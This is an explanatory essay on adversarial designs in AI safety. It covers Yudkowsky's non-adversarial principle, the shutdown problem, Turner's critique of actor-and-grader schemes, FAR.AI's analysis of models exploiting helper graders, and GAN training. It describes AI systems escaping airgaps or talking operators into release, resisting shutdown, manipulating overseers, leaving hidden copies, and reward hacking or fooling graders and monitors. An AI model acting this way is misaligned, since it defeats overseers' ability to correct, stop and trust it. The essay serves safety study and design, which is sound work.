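# Adversarial Components in AI Safety Methods and AI Systems That Oppose Their Overseers

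## The non-adversarial principle and what counts as an adversary

The non-adversarial principle is a proposed design rule for advanced artificial intelligence. Under the rule, an AI system should be designed so that it and the people who run it never come into conflict, and nobody should build a computation that searches for ways to hurt or outwit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on aligning AI with human aims, set out the rule on Arbital, a website of collaboratively written explanations. The main source is Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, and Yudkowsky developed the idea in several companion entries from 2016 and 2017.

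Several respected methods for making AI safer look like plain violations of this rule because they train one model to beat another, fool a judge or break a safeguard. A team at Google DeepMind, for example, trained language models in a format where one solves a mathematics problem, a second attacks the solution, and a third decides whether the solution is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) that the attacking model may lie, and that they would still consider the method to be working correctly. Perhaps the methods are unwise, the rule is too broad, or Yudkowsky had a different kind of adversary in mind. To find out, we have to look at what each part of such a system searches for and who loses when the search succeeds.

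### Components, graders and games

An AI system's overseers are the people responsible for it, who judge its behaviour and can correct or stop it. Yudkowsky mostly calls them "operators" or "programmers". A component is a model, or a role that a model plays, within a larger training or oversight process. A grader scores a component's output and may be a program, another model or a person.

Four families of methods set components against each other:

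- In generative adversarial training, a generator produces artificial samples, such as images, while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
- In red-teaming, people or models search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and in adversarial training developers then train the system on those inputs.
- In a prover–verifier game, a prover writes solutions meant to convince a verifier, and the verifier learns to accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones.
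- In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who decides which of them to believe.

Most of these methods use training by reward or something close to it. A model produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, this amounts to a search for behaviours that score highly, even if the model itself does no planning. A model that weighs options before it answers runs a second search within its own reasoning.

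The score is only a proxy for what the overseers want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose, and they compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework. Training can become a search for ways to mislead the grader even when nobody has put an adversary into the design. In every set-up that Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried, a single model trained on the scores of a language-model judge learned to fool the judge.

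A contest between components adds a second player and is usually modeled as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies, the textbook example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability *p*, the first expects to win *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 pennies by showing heads, and 1 − 2*p* by showing tails. The first player can therefore win on average unless *p* is one half. When both players show heads half the time, they are in what game theorists call an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

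People who design contests between models hope for an equilibrium in which the best strategy is the one they want, such as producing realistic images or giving true answers. Making the game zero-sum does not guarantee this, because that only fixes the sum of the two players' payoffs, and the overseers are not players. The overseers may gain or lose from a round whichever side wins.

### The rule and the reasons for it

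Yudkowsky's argument for the principle starts from responsibility. Everything that happens inside a computer, including any code that an AI later writes for itself, follows from code that people chose to run. If some of that code searches for ways to hurt its makers, they went wrong before any harm occurred, and they are wasting computing power on it even if it never finds a way. He compares this to building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again, which nobody would do.

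He combines this with a view of agents as searches. On this view, an AI tasked with putting a strawberry on a plate is a computation that searches imaginable strategies for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. Saying that the AI "wants" something describes what its search selects for and implies nothing about feelings.

Yudkowsky's main example is Internet access. Designers who want to keep an AI offline may first think of an airgap, which means leaving its computers physically unconnected to any network. If the airgap is their main plan, they are relying on a search for routes to the Internet to find nothing. They must have blocked every route that the search might consider, including kinds of route they never thought of. He mentions an AI that produces mobile-phone signals by modulating its memory accesses, and one that talks its operators into letting it out. He points out that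 neither would be a real surprise, because any route a person can list is one that people have already thought of. Even if the designers did block every route, they would have trouble ever being confident that they had.

He thinks designers should first ask how to build an AI that would not try to do anything on the Internet if it suddenly had access. He would still leave the machine unconnected afterwards, as a fallback that the plan does not expect to need. Nuclear power plants similarly have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but nobody plans a meltdown and relies on the shell to make it acceptable. If an AI behind an airgap did try to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

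Wasted computing power is a minor concern, and it disappears if the overseers get something useful out of the hostile search, as red-teamers hope to. The possibility of strategies that nobody foresaw is more serious, but how serious depends on the searcher. It matters a lot for a system that is better at finding plans than its overseers are at anticipating them, but hardly arises for a small image generator.

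### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky's most detailed account of what the principle would require concerns an off-switch. In *Shutdown problem* (2016), he asks how to build an AI that safely suspends itself to disk when somebody presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to keep anyone from pressing it. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a phrase that is also the title of an Alignment Forum entry, *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*. The reasoning applies by default to any AI that understands the world well enough to see that no coffee will arrive if it stops running.

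The designers of an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee might try to remove the conflict one clause at a time.

The designers first make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, so it has no motive to remove the button. But it still can't fetch coffee while suspended, so its search favours plans in which the button exists and nobody presses it.

Next they add that the AI should want somebody to press the button whenever the humans want that. The conflict is then over what the humans want. The AI would prefer that they not want to press the button, and reassuring them or hiding a mistake from them would serve that preference. Arbital therefore has a separate condition that the AI should have no wish to steer the operators either away from pressing or towards it. To see why both halves are necessary, let *C* be the value that the AI places on a delivered coffee and *S* the value that it places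 on suspending itself when asked. If *S* is less than *C*, the AI gains by keeping the humans from wanting to press. If *S* is greater than *C*, it gains by alarming them until they do. In this simple model, only exact equality removes both motives.

The designers then add a clause that makes the AI want to shut down once someone presses the button. The AI can comply and still build a second program beforehand to fetch the coffee. So the AI must also want nothing to happen besides an orderly suspension. LessWrong's version of *Shutdown problem* describes two ways this can go wrong. The AI might leave behind a hidden copy of itself that pursues the old goal, or it might pursue shutdown so single-mindedly that it uses all the matter in the universe to guarantee that it stays off.

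Another approach is to keep the AI from thinking about the shutdown button at all. This is difficult because the world contains a shutdown button, so the hypothesis that best explains the AI's observations will include one too, and a general search for good hypotheses will tend to find that hypothesis. Yudkowsky knew of no general way to prevent this by dividing the world into permitted and forbidden subjects.

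He blames the pattern on a combination of two tendencies. The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. The second is what he calls the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which designers rule out one plan and the search moves on to the most similar plan that they did not rule out. Many searches that people want to run contain smaller searches that they don't want. For example, a sufficiently capable search for ways to fetch coffee includes a search for ways to avoid interruption. He calls implementing the principle a major open problem, so for now it is a goal that designers have no known procedure for meeting.

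The button also raises the question of how much an AI needs to agree with its overseers. Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, distinguishes an AI that leaves an off-switch alone from one that wants the switch to work. The second kind might helpfully notice and report damage to the switch, but it might also replace the switch with its own version or shut itself off "extra hard". Safety measures mostly come into play after something has gone wrong, when other things may have gone wrong unnoticed, and he thinks this is a bad time for an AI to be enthusiastic about them. He therefore recommends aiming for tolerance in practice, except that an AI that rewrites its own code needs a positive reason to keep a safety measure that exists only as code. If it is indifferent, it will tend to leave the measure out of its next version.

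Yudkowsky's *Generalized principle of cognitive alignment* describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the AI understands that its programmers may have built the wrong AI and treats their reaching for the button as evidence that letting it keep running would do harm. He admits that this may require a complicated state of mind that nobody is sure how to get right, and that designers might prefer a perfected version of "utility indifference", a scheme for making the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

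### Direction, limitation and opposition

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by how they bring about good behaviour. Direction means the AI wants to do the right thing in some area. Limitation means it does not think or act in areas where its designers have not finished aligning it. Opposition means trying to stop the AI from succeeding at the wrong thing, assuming it would do the wrong thing if it could.

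Directing, limiting and opposing an AI lead to different results in the Internet example. A successfully directed AI with full access uses it well, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI that suddenly gains a connection does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet approved the Internet as a subject for it to think about. Under opposition, the designers airgap the computers, put the processors inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and hope these barriers hold. A possible fourth heading, stabilising, would cover ordinary engineering faults such as memory leaks and numerical errors, which have little to do with conflict.

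Designers can comply with the principle through direction or limitation. Direction means aligning the AI well enough in an area that the overseers would not mind if its search there succeeded. Where the AI is not aligned that well, limitation means it should not search at all. For the shutdown button, direction means the AI wants the button to follow the operators' decisions and does not want to influence those decisions either way. An AI that never thinks about the button is limited instead. A lever that cuts the electricity to the whole computing centre is a form of opposition, and the designers may install one as long as their plan does not depend on it.

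Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* turns this ordering into advice for designers. They should first imagine that there are no boxes or barriers and ask whether the AI would want to hurt anyone, then add the barriers afterwards. Part of the reason is that a designer who has a strong box in mind is less likely to concentrate on what the AI inside it wants.

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposes an extreme version of the same exercise. Designers should ask what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would do something terrible, then only ignorance and weakness were holding it back, and he treats that as a bug however unlikely the scenario. If NASA's engineers learned that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket, they would fix the code even if the alignment were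 a century away, because the failure shows that the program handles some general case badly. He also objects to having programmers watch for sudden gains in an AI's abilities and press a pause button, since this relies on their being fast enough. He would have the AI detect such gains itself and pause until somebody has approved them.

In a discussion beneath Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one commenter asks whether a system has to stay safe even if one of its subsystems becomes omniscient and the others do not. He finds this ambitious and doubts that one subsystem would get far ahead unnoticed. The reply is that a system is flawed if it becomes dangerous when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, and that its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit A or suspend itself. The two disagree more about how likely such a gap is than about whether it would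 be dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to any method that uses one model to keep another in check.

### Three readings of the rule

Yudkowsky states the principle in several ways on the same page, and at least three separate claims can come out of it.

On the no-conflict reading, the overseers and the AI system as a whole should by design never come into conflict. The system's parts may work against each other as long as the whole does not work against the overseers. Similarly, when a football squad splits in two for a practice match, each half tries to beat the other, but neither is playing against the coach.

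The no-hostile-search reading is stricter. On this reading, nobody should ever run a computation that searches for ways to hurt the overseers, however small or well contained it is. For example, an assistant might have a planner that works out how to deceive the user and a filter that reliably discards those plans. The assistant passes the no-conflict reading because the user is never deceived, but it fails this one because the planner searched for ways to deceive them.

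The no-cross-purposes reading, that no part of a design should work to undo what another part does, comes from the toaster example. It would rule out contests that have nothing to do with people, but it would allow an AI whose parts all cooperated on escaping, so it cannot replace the other readings. Its support in the text is also thin. The example comes right after a remark about boxing an AI and having it search for a way out, so the heating element and the refrigerator most naturally stand for the AI and its box. On that interpretation, Yudkowsky is mocking designers who build a threat and a defence against it in the same project, not objecting to competition between parts as such. Other writers have since applied the principle to parts, objecting to designs in which one component looks for plans that trick the component that grades them.

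On their face, generative adversarial networks and debate both violate the non-adversarial principle under the no-cross-purposes reading. A generator improves by making a discriminator fail, and a debater wins when its opponent loses. Deciding whether either method violates the principle under the other two readings takes further argument. Arbital's entry on the principle does not discuss either method, so any verdict on them is an interpretation. The entry is also about "sufficiently advanced" AI, which many networks trained this way clearly are not. Yudkowsky has separately objected to plans that play AIs off against each other, because capable enough AIs could cooperate at their overseers' expense. That objection does not depend on the principle.

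The argument that a generative adversarial network violates the non-adversarial principle needs the premise that fooling the discriminator hurts the people who built the network. Ordinarily it doesn't, because they want convincing images and a fooled discriminator is a sign that they are getting them.

Debate is harder to reconcile with the non-adversarial principle. If the judge is a person, a model rewarded for winning searches for statements that person will believe, some of which may be false. This comes close to pitting the AI's wits against human wits, which Yudkowsky explicitly rules out. When the solution under attack is correct, the plan also has the same structure as the airgap, because the overseers are relying on a search for a persuasive falsehood to fail. However, the overseers asked for this search, and it also finds real mistakes when there are any. Brown-Cohen and Kenton,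 whose judge is a language model standing in for human judgement, add that after training they use only the solver's first answer and discard the attacker's contribution. The strength of this defence depends on how often a persuasive lie convinces the judge to reject a correct answer, which only experiments can settle.

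## How to tell whether a component works against its overseers

Knowing whether a design gives a component an opponent is not enough to tell whether the component works against its overseers. Four questions help to determine this. Each draws on an existing argument about adversarial designs, but the combination is original to this report.

1. What does the component search for?
2. Would the overseers mind if the search succeeded?
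3. Do the overseers receive what the search finds, as a report or a training signal, before it can do harm?
4. Does safety rest on another component winning, or is that only a fallback?

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and grades its programs with automatic tests. The company wants programs that work, but training selects for programs that pass the tests. An accurate description of what training searches for has to mention the tests, because the problem is programs that pass them without working.

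The question about success comes from Arbital's entry on directing, limiting and opposing an AI, which says to run a search only if the overseers would not mind it succeeding. The company would be happy with most successes, since most programs that pass the tests also work. It would be unhappy with a program that passes by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers. The overseers therefore have to consider the highest-scoring results the search could find, as well as the typical ones. A strong model may quickly find a trick that a weak one never would, so the answer can differ for two models with the same grader.

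A harmful result can still be useful if the right people see it first. If engineers read each program before anyone runs it, they can learn from a program that cheats what is wrong with their tests. If the company ships whatever passes, its customers will discover the problem instead. A training signal can serve the same purpose as a report if it goes to the right component. Training the grader to reject the cheat fixes a fault, but rewarding the model for the cheat teaches it to cheat again.

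The company might also add a second model that reads every program and flags cheating. The second model is a fallback if the company has other good reasons to expect honest programs. But if the company expects the first model to cheat whenever it can and trusts the second to catch it every time, the plan has the same structure as Yudkowsky's airgap.

If the overseers would accept anything the search could find, it hardly matters who receives the findings or who wins. If they would object to some of the findings, that alone means the component violates the principle under the no-hostile-search reading. Under the no-conflict reading, the component may still be acceptable if its harmful findings reliably reach the overseers first.

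### Turner's objection to actors and graders

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) takes the strictest position on such designs in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. He considers proposals in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. For example, designers who want an enormous number of diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train the actor to propose the plans that the grader rates most highly.

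Suppose the training works as intended, so the actor's only aim is a high rating. A plan that produces many diamonds may earn a high rating, but a plan that leads the grader to a wildly mistaken prediction may earn a higher one, and the actor has no reason of its own to prefer the diamonds. Turner concludes that such an actor is searching for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that make a system go wrong. The grader, meanwhile, has to avoid being tricked. He quotes Yudkowsky's toaster example and says that the design violates the non-adversarial principle because its parts work against each other.

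The argument would hold even if diamonds were easy to define. People who grade an AI on whether it has picked five flowers know what a flower is. Turner objects that the AI aims at their evaluation, which a plan unrelated to flowers might still corrupt. The problem can arise even if the actor tampers with no machine. For example, the designers could score each plan by the rating that Albert Einstein would have given it after some reflection. The actor cannot influence Einstein, who is dead, but there may still be a plan that would have fooled him.

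Turner thinks an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond plans would not make diamonds if it became superintelligent, because evaluations and diamonds are different kinds of thing. He therefore disagrees with the usual view that the grade is a close but imperfect proxy. He compares this AI with two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white, and expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent.

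His main illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She has two options, both unrealistic. She can make him care extremely strongly about doing things she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which gives her "evaluation-child". Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives her "value-child".

The two boys may behave alike while evaluation-child knows little about his mother's judgement, but they diverge as he learns how it goes wrong. For instance, if she has a crush on his gym teacher, she may overrate any plan that takes her son near the gym, and he will start going there. If he were intelligent enough, he could look for an argument so persuasive that she would give him top marks for anything. He now has a reason to deceive his mother, even though he is the child she asked for.

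Value-child also makes predictions and compares options. In Turner's story, he arrives at school, hears his friends talking about the video game *Fortnite*, and expects to daydream about it in math class and learn less. He wants to pay attention in class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He evaluates plans along the way without trying to find the plan with the highest evaluation.

Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent called tailcalled suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would be overestimating the plan. But value-child would regret the error and try to avoid others like it, whereas evaluation-child would be glad to find an error in his mother's judgement.

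Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He recommends giving up on every scheme that motivates an AI to get high grades, rather than trying to rescue such schemes with more graders or cleverer ones. He makes an exception for very restricted choices. If the grader gives one point to a single plan that the designers wrote down in advance and none to any other, the actor cannot fool it. This protection disappears when people want a plan they could not have specified themselves, which is usually why they want an AI's help.

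### Being trained by a grader and wanting its grades

Turner limits his argument to what the finished AI is trying to do, and he does not object to using a grader during training. For example, if trainers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the agent may learn to seek diamonds, and it need not have any interest in the reward.

Turner illustrates the difference with two scenarios about a man called Bill. In the first, Bill finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, but past experience has taught him to spend a few more seconds generating ideas first. Reward shaped these habits, but Bill wants his diamonds back. In the second, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and he studies neuroscience to find better ways of deluding himself. Turner counts only the second Bill as optimising for a grade.

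The distinction matters for the test because training with a grader can involve two searches, one by the training procedure and one in the model's reasoning. Turner's argument is about the model's search. The training procedure can reward tricks even when the model is not trying to trick anyone, as happened when Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a single model on a judge's scores. Designers who train with a grader therefore have to ask whether they would mind if either search succeeded.

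It is also hard to infer a model's motives from its behaviour alone. A child who cares only about his mother's evaluation of his work (evaluation-child) and one who cares about working hard (value-child) will both do their homework when they can't fool her. Overseers who rely on having trained a model like value-child therefore need some evidence of its motives besides its good behaviour.

### Replies from other researchers

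One commenter on Turner's essays took him to be telling people not to build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans. The commenter argued that this might be acceptable if planning turned out to be of little use, or if somebody could persuade developers to avoid it. Otherwise, people will have to work out how to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner replied that he has nothing against planning. He objects to making an AI pursue a grader's output when it could pursue diamonds directly, because the designers then need a grader that withstands every plan the AI might think of. He did not claim that his alternative was safe in itself, and wrote that such an AI would kill you if it had bad values.

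Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised the concern that an AI that does not pick the best of all possible plans would lose a fair contest to one that does. Turner thought the opposite. An agent that considers every plan also considers the ones best suited to deceiving it, so it has to spend effort protecting its judgement from them. He thought a sensible agent would save that effort by not searching where such plans are found.

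Dai replied that an agent which rules out some plans still chooses the best-looking plan from the rest, and that people who plan this way still get scammed and join cults. Turner said that he rarely considers more than three plans at once, and that most scams have a scammer behind them. Dai countered that people also arrive at disastrous ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking, with as many chances to come up with a dangerous idea. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that value-child does not search for them.

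Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison in a comment on Turner's essay, which he thought pointed out the failures of grading but ignored the matching failures of instilling values. He argued that any strong search gives bad results if it aims at slightly the wrong thing. An AI that wants high grades may trick the grader, but designers who try to instil values directly may instil the wrong ones. The mother might get an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Trainers might reward an AI for a picture of diamonds that they mistook for real ones, and it would learn to want pictures. Or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI would later fill the universe with clear quartz.

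Turner answered that the actor-and-grader design needs both a grader that truly tracks diamonds and an actor that truly pursues its grades, and that even then it yields no diamonds, whereas an AI that truly values diamonds makes them. He added that values can be somewhat off without ruining everything. People love their mothers for decades without an exactly correct version of that love, and removing one small influence on an agent's decisions changes only some of them. Shah said graders can be imperfect too, since a grader only needs to be robust enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its errors.

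He also argued that the complaint about cross-purposes applies to instilling good values. A person who tries this works to make the AI's values match her own, while the AI searches for actions that score well by the values it actually has. Where the two sets of values differ, her work and its search conflict. Another commenter replied that such an AI has no incentive to widen the difference, whereas an AI that wants high grades benefits from finding one. The reply is right about the AI's motives, but the difference harms the overseers in either case.

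In a later exchange, Turner said he considered it very, very hard to produce an AI that reliably pursues a grader's evaluations, and moderately hard or hard to produce one that pursues an intended value. He guessed that Shah would call both hard. Shah could not confirm this because he was unsure what counted as optimising for a grader. Turner's sample code for an agent that values diamonds contained a loop that kept modifying a plan to raise its diamond score, which looked to Shah like an actor optimising for a grader. Turner's argument depends on a clear distinction between using an evaluation and pursuing it, and the two never agreed on how to draw it.

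They agreed more on practical matters. Shah said he would still want methods such as debate even if the aim were an AI with direct goals, because they could help trainers notice when an AI had picked up a subtly wrong value. Turner agreed that training with debate would give agents direct goals, and said that people would thankfully not get AIs that optimise for grades, so he does not expect debate training to produce the kind of mind he argues against.

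Dai's other objection drew on human institutions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had compared graders with people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Dai extended the comparison to the movement's funders, who have to judge many proposals, some of which may come from people trying to mislead them. Nobody thinks that this dooms grant-making from the start, and funders respond by making their evaluations harder to fool. Turner replied that funders have to protect themselves because the world already contains people who chase status and power, but that somebody designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about impressing the funders.

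In his reply, he explains why grant-making is a poor model for a new design. Most applicants are no cleverer than the funders and can send only a few proposals, whereas an AI might consider millions. This does not show that a fallible grader is useless, since funders manage with fallible ones.

### How search makes rare mistakes likely

The number of options matters because choosing the highest-rated one favours options that the grader has overrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it can grow quickly as the number of options increases.

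Suppose that one plan in 10,000 fools the grader into giving a top score, which no honest plan reaches. A search draws *N* plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score. It chooses a fooling plan whenever the sample contains at least one. Each plan has a chance of 9,999 in 10,000 of being honest, so the chance of choosing a fooling plan is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*N*</sup>.

This comes to about 1% for the best of 100 plans, about 63% for the best of 10,000, and almost 100% for the best of 100,000, even though the grader is equally good in all three cases.

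An actor that understands the grader will not draw its plans at random. If plans that fool the grader come up a hundred times as often as they would at random, they make up one in 100 proposals, and the same formula gives much larger figures.

| Plans considered | One in 10,000 fools the grader | One in 100 fools the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |
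| 100,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures are relevant to Turner's remark that he rarely considers more than three plans. Shah objected that a short list is no protection in itself, because the risk depends on how the agent came up with it. Three plans from an actor that knows the grader's weaknesses are about a hundred times as risky as three random ones. Evaluation-child would try to move from the left-hand column to the right. If Turner is correct, value-child would try to get the risk below the left-hand column, since he wants to avoid plans that fool him.

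The risk is lower than in the example if some honest plans also earn the top score, because the search may then choose one of them. Overseers could make this more likely by capping the score at a level that good plans can reach, but a large search may then also find many bad plans at the cap.

Correcting the grader after each discovery makes the search much less likely to choose a fooling plan. Suppose the fooling plans come in ten equally common kinds, each accounting for one plan in 100,000, and the search picks the plan the grader rates highest out of 10,000. Whenever it picks a fooling plan, the overseers notice and teach the grader to reject every plan of that kind. The chance of picking a fooling plan starts at 63%, falls to 39% once they have removed five kinds, and is just under 10% when one kind remains. On average, they need about 35 picks to find and remove all ten.

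During those 35 choices, the search selects ten fooling plans. If the overseers inspect each plan before anyone carries it out, they receive ten useful reports. If a system with the same search and grader acts on each plan at once, the overseers have ten accidents to learn from instead, and a single irreversible accident might end the process.

Correction also depends on the overseers recognising the trick. Suppose they can spot and remove nine of the ten kinds, but the tenth fools them as thoroughly as it fools the grader. The highest-scoring of 10,000 plans will then use the tenth kind just under 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 about 63% of the time. The overseers' records will show no further mistakes by the grader, because they cannot see the ones it still makes. If the actor also learns from its scores, each reward will make the remaining trick more common.

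### When a model has an incentive to exploit its helpers

Many plans for aligning AI use helper models to train or check a main system, which is the one that acts in the world, for example by talking to users. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI rated such methods on how able the main system would be to exploit its helpers and how strong an incentive it would have to do so. These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements.

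| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, including adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

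A learned reward model predicts how people would rate an output. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge reliably alone. Both methods rate high for incentive because the helper's judgment is the training signal. Fooling the helper raises the score, so training selects partly for whatever fools it.

Training can find a helper's weaknesses even if the model never aims to exploit them. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be a relatively stupid process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. This is compatible with Turner's point that a model can learn from rewards without wanting them. A model may also try to deceive a helper on purpose if it has goals of its own and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are training or testing it.

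A main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and its information about the helper. It may have to produce an exploit in a single pass through its network, or it may have a large cluster of computers. It may have only a general description of how the helper evaluates outputs, be able to submit queries and see the answers, or have the helper's full code and parameters. Keeping the helper's workings secret gives limited protection, because human researchers have often fooled models whose workings they could not see.

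Imitation learning has a lower rating because its objective is to match examples of human behaviour. A model optimised too hard for this objective overfits to its examples, which is a fairly mild fault. But imitation stops at roughly human performance. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to exceed that level by having an imitation-trained model query copies of itself and then training on the results. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. However, it also has good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through a tree of questions.

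Overseers can use human feedback to repair a reward model during training, as they did in the example with ten kinds of trick. FAR.AI warns that the main system may find new tricks faster than people can correct the old ones, or may learn to trick the people instead. Scalable oversight should help people avoid being tricked, but it doesn't protect against an output that deceives both the person and their AI helper. One LessWrong commenter was more optimistic about the speed of correction. They argued that poor robustness means needing too many human judgements to teach the reward model to recognise each trick, and they expected larger models to need fewer.

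The risk is lower when the helper only evaluates the main system and provides no training signal, because the main system then cannot learn by trial and error which outputs get past the check. If developers use the results to abandon training runs or change settings, they will still tend to select models that pass, much as researchers do when they repeatedly adjust a model against the same test set. Even a single final check gives a model with long-term goals and situational awareness a reason to cheat, although it would have to succeed on its first attempt with only partial knowledge of the test.

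All of this assumes that somebody can fool the helpers. FAR.AI believed that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system then in use for non-trivial tasks. Its evidence included KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that people will solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It therefore favoured research on alignment methods that still work when a helper fails.

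## Generative adversarial training and learned graders

In the example with ten kinds of trick, the overseers had to notice each trick themselves before they could teach the grader to reject it. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, automates this step. Training repeatedly shows the grader the latest attempts to fool it, so a trick that works in one round tends to fail soon afterwards.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a way to produce artificial data and tested it on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. The paper compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, although the designers of a GAN, unlike the police, want the fakes to pass.

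### How the contest works

The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a sample such as an image. Different random numbers give different images. The discriminator, *D*, receives an image, *x*, and outputs an estimate of the probability that the image is real.

Training alternates between the two networks. On the discriminator's turn, the program gives it real and generated images, then adjusts its parameters so that it labels both more accurately. The program always has the correct labels because it tracks where each image came from. On the generator's turn, the program calculates which small changes to the generator's parameters would make the discriminator more likely to label generated images as real, then makes those changes. The generator never receives real images, so everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator.

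Both networks are trained on the same quantity:

*V*(*D*, *G*) = E<sub>*x*</sub>[log *D*(*x*)] + E<sub>*z*</sub>[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images scores near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images scores near 0. The game is zero-sum because the discriminator's updates raise *V* and the generator's updates lower it. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and slightly better images hardly change *V*. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has the same resting point but gives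 a stronger training signal at that stage.

To find the best discriminator for a given generator, consider one image that has probability *p*<sub>data</sub> in the real data and *p*<sub>g</sub> in the generator's output. It contributes *p*<sub>data</sub> log *D* + *p*<sub>g</sub> log(1 − *D*) to *V*. The slope of this expression is *p*<sub>data</sub>/*D* − *p*<sub>g</sub>/(1 − *D*), which equals zero when

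*D* = *p*<sub>data</sub> / (*p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>g</sub>).

An image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output should therefore score 3/4, and one equally common in both should score 1/2.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, the generator achieves the lowest possible *V*, −log 4, only by matching the data distribution exactly. For any other generator, *V* is higher by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's distribution and the data's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. At equilibrium, the generator reproduces the distribution of the data its designers chose, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every input.

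### A discriminator that learns and one that stops

Suppose the data contain only two outcomes, A and B, in equal proportion, and the generator produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38, and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. B scores higher because the generator produces too little of it, so the generator can raise its average score by producing more B.

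If the discriminator relearns after every small change, the scores move as the generator does.

| Share of A in the generator's output | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The advantage of producing B shrinks to zero at an even split. If the generator overshoots to 40%, A scores higher, which pushes the generator back.

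If the designers freeze the discriminator at its first scores, 0.38 for A and 0.71 for B, the generator raises its average score every time it replaces an A with a B. The average rises from 0.45 at the start to 0.55 at an even split, which matches the data, and to 0.71 when the generator produces only B. By the Jensen–Shannon measure, the generator ends about four times as far from the data as it began, despite its much higher score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned about a failure of this kind, which they called "the Helvetica scenario", where a generator that trains too long without an update to the discriminator turns many different random inputs into the same image.

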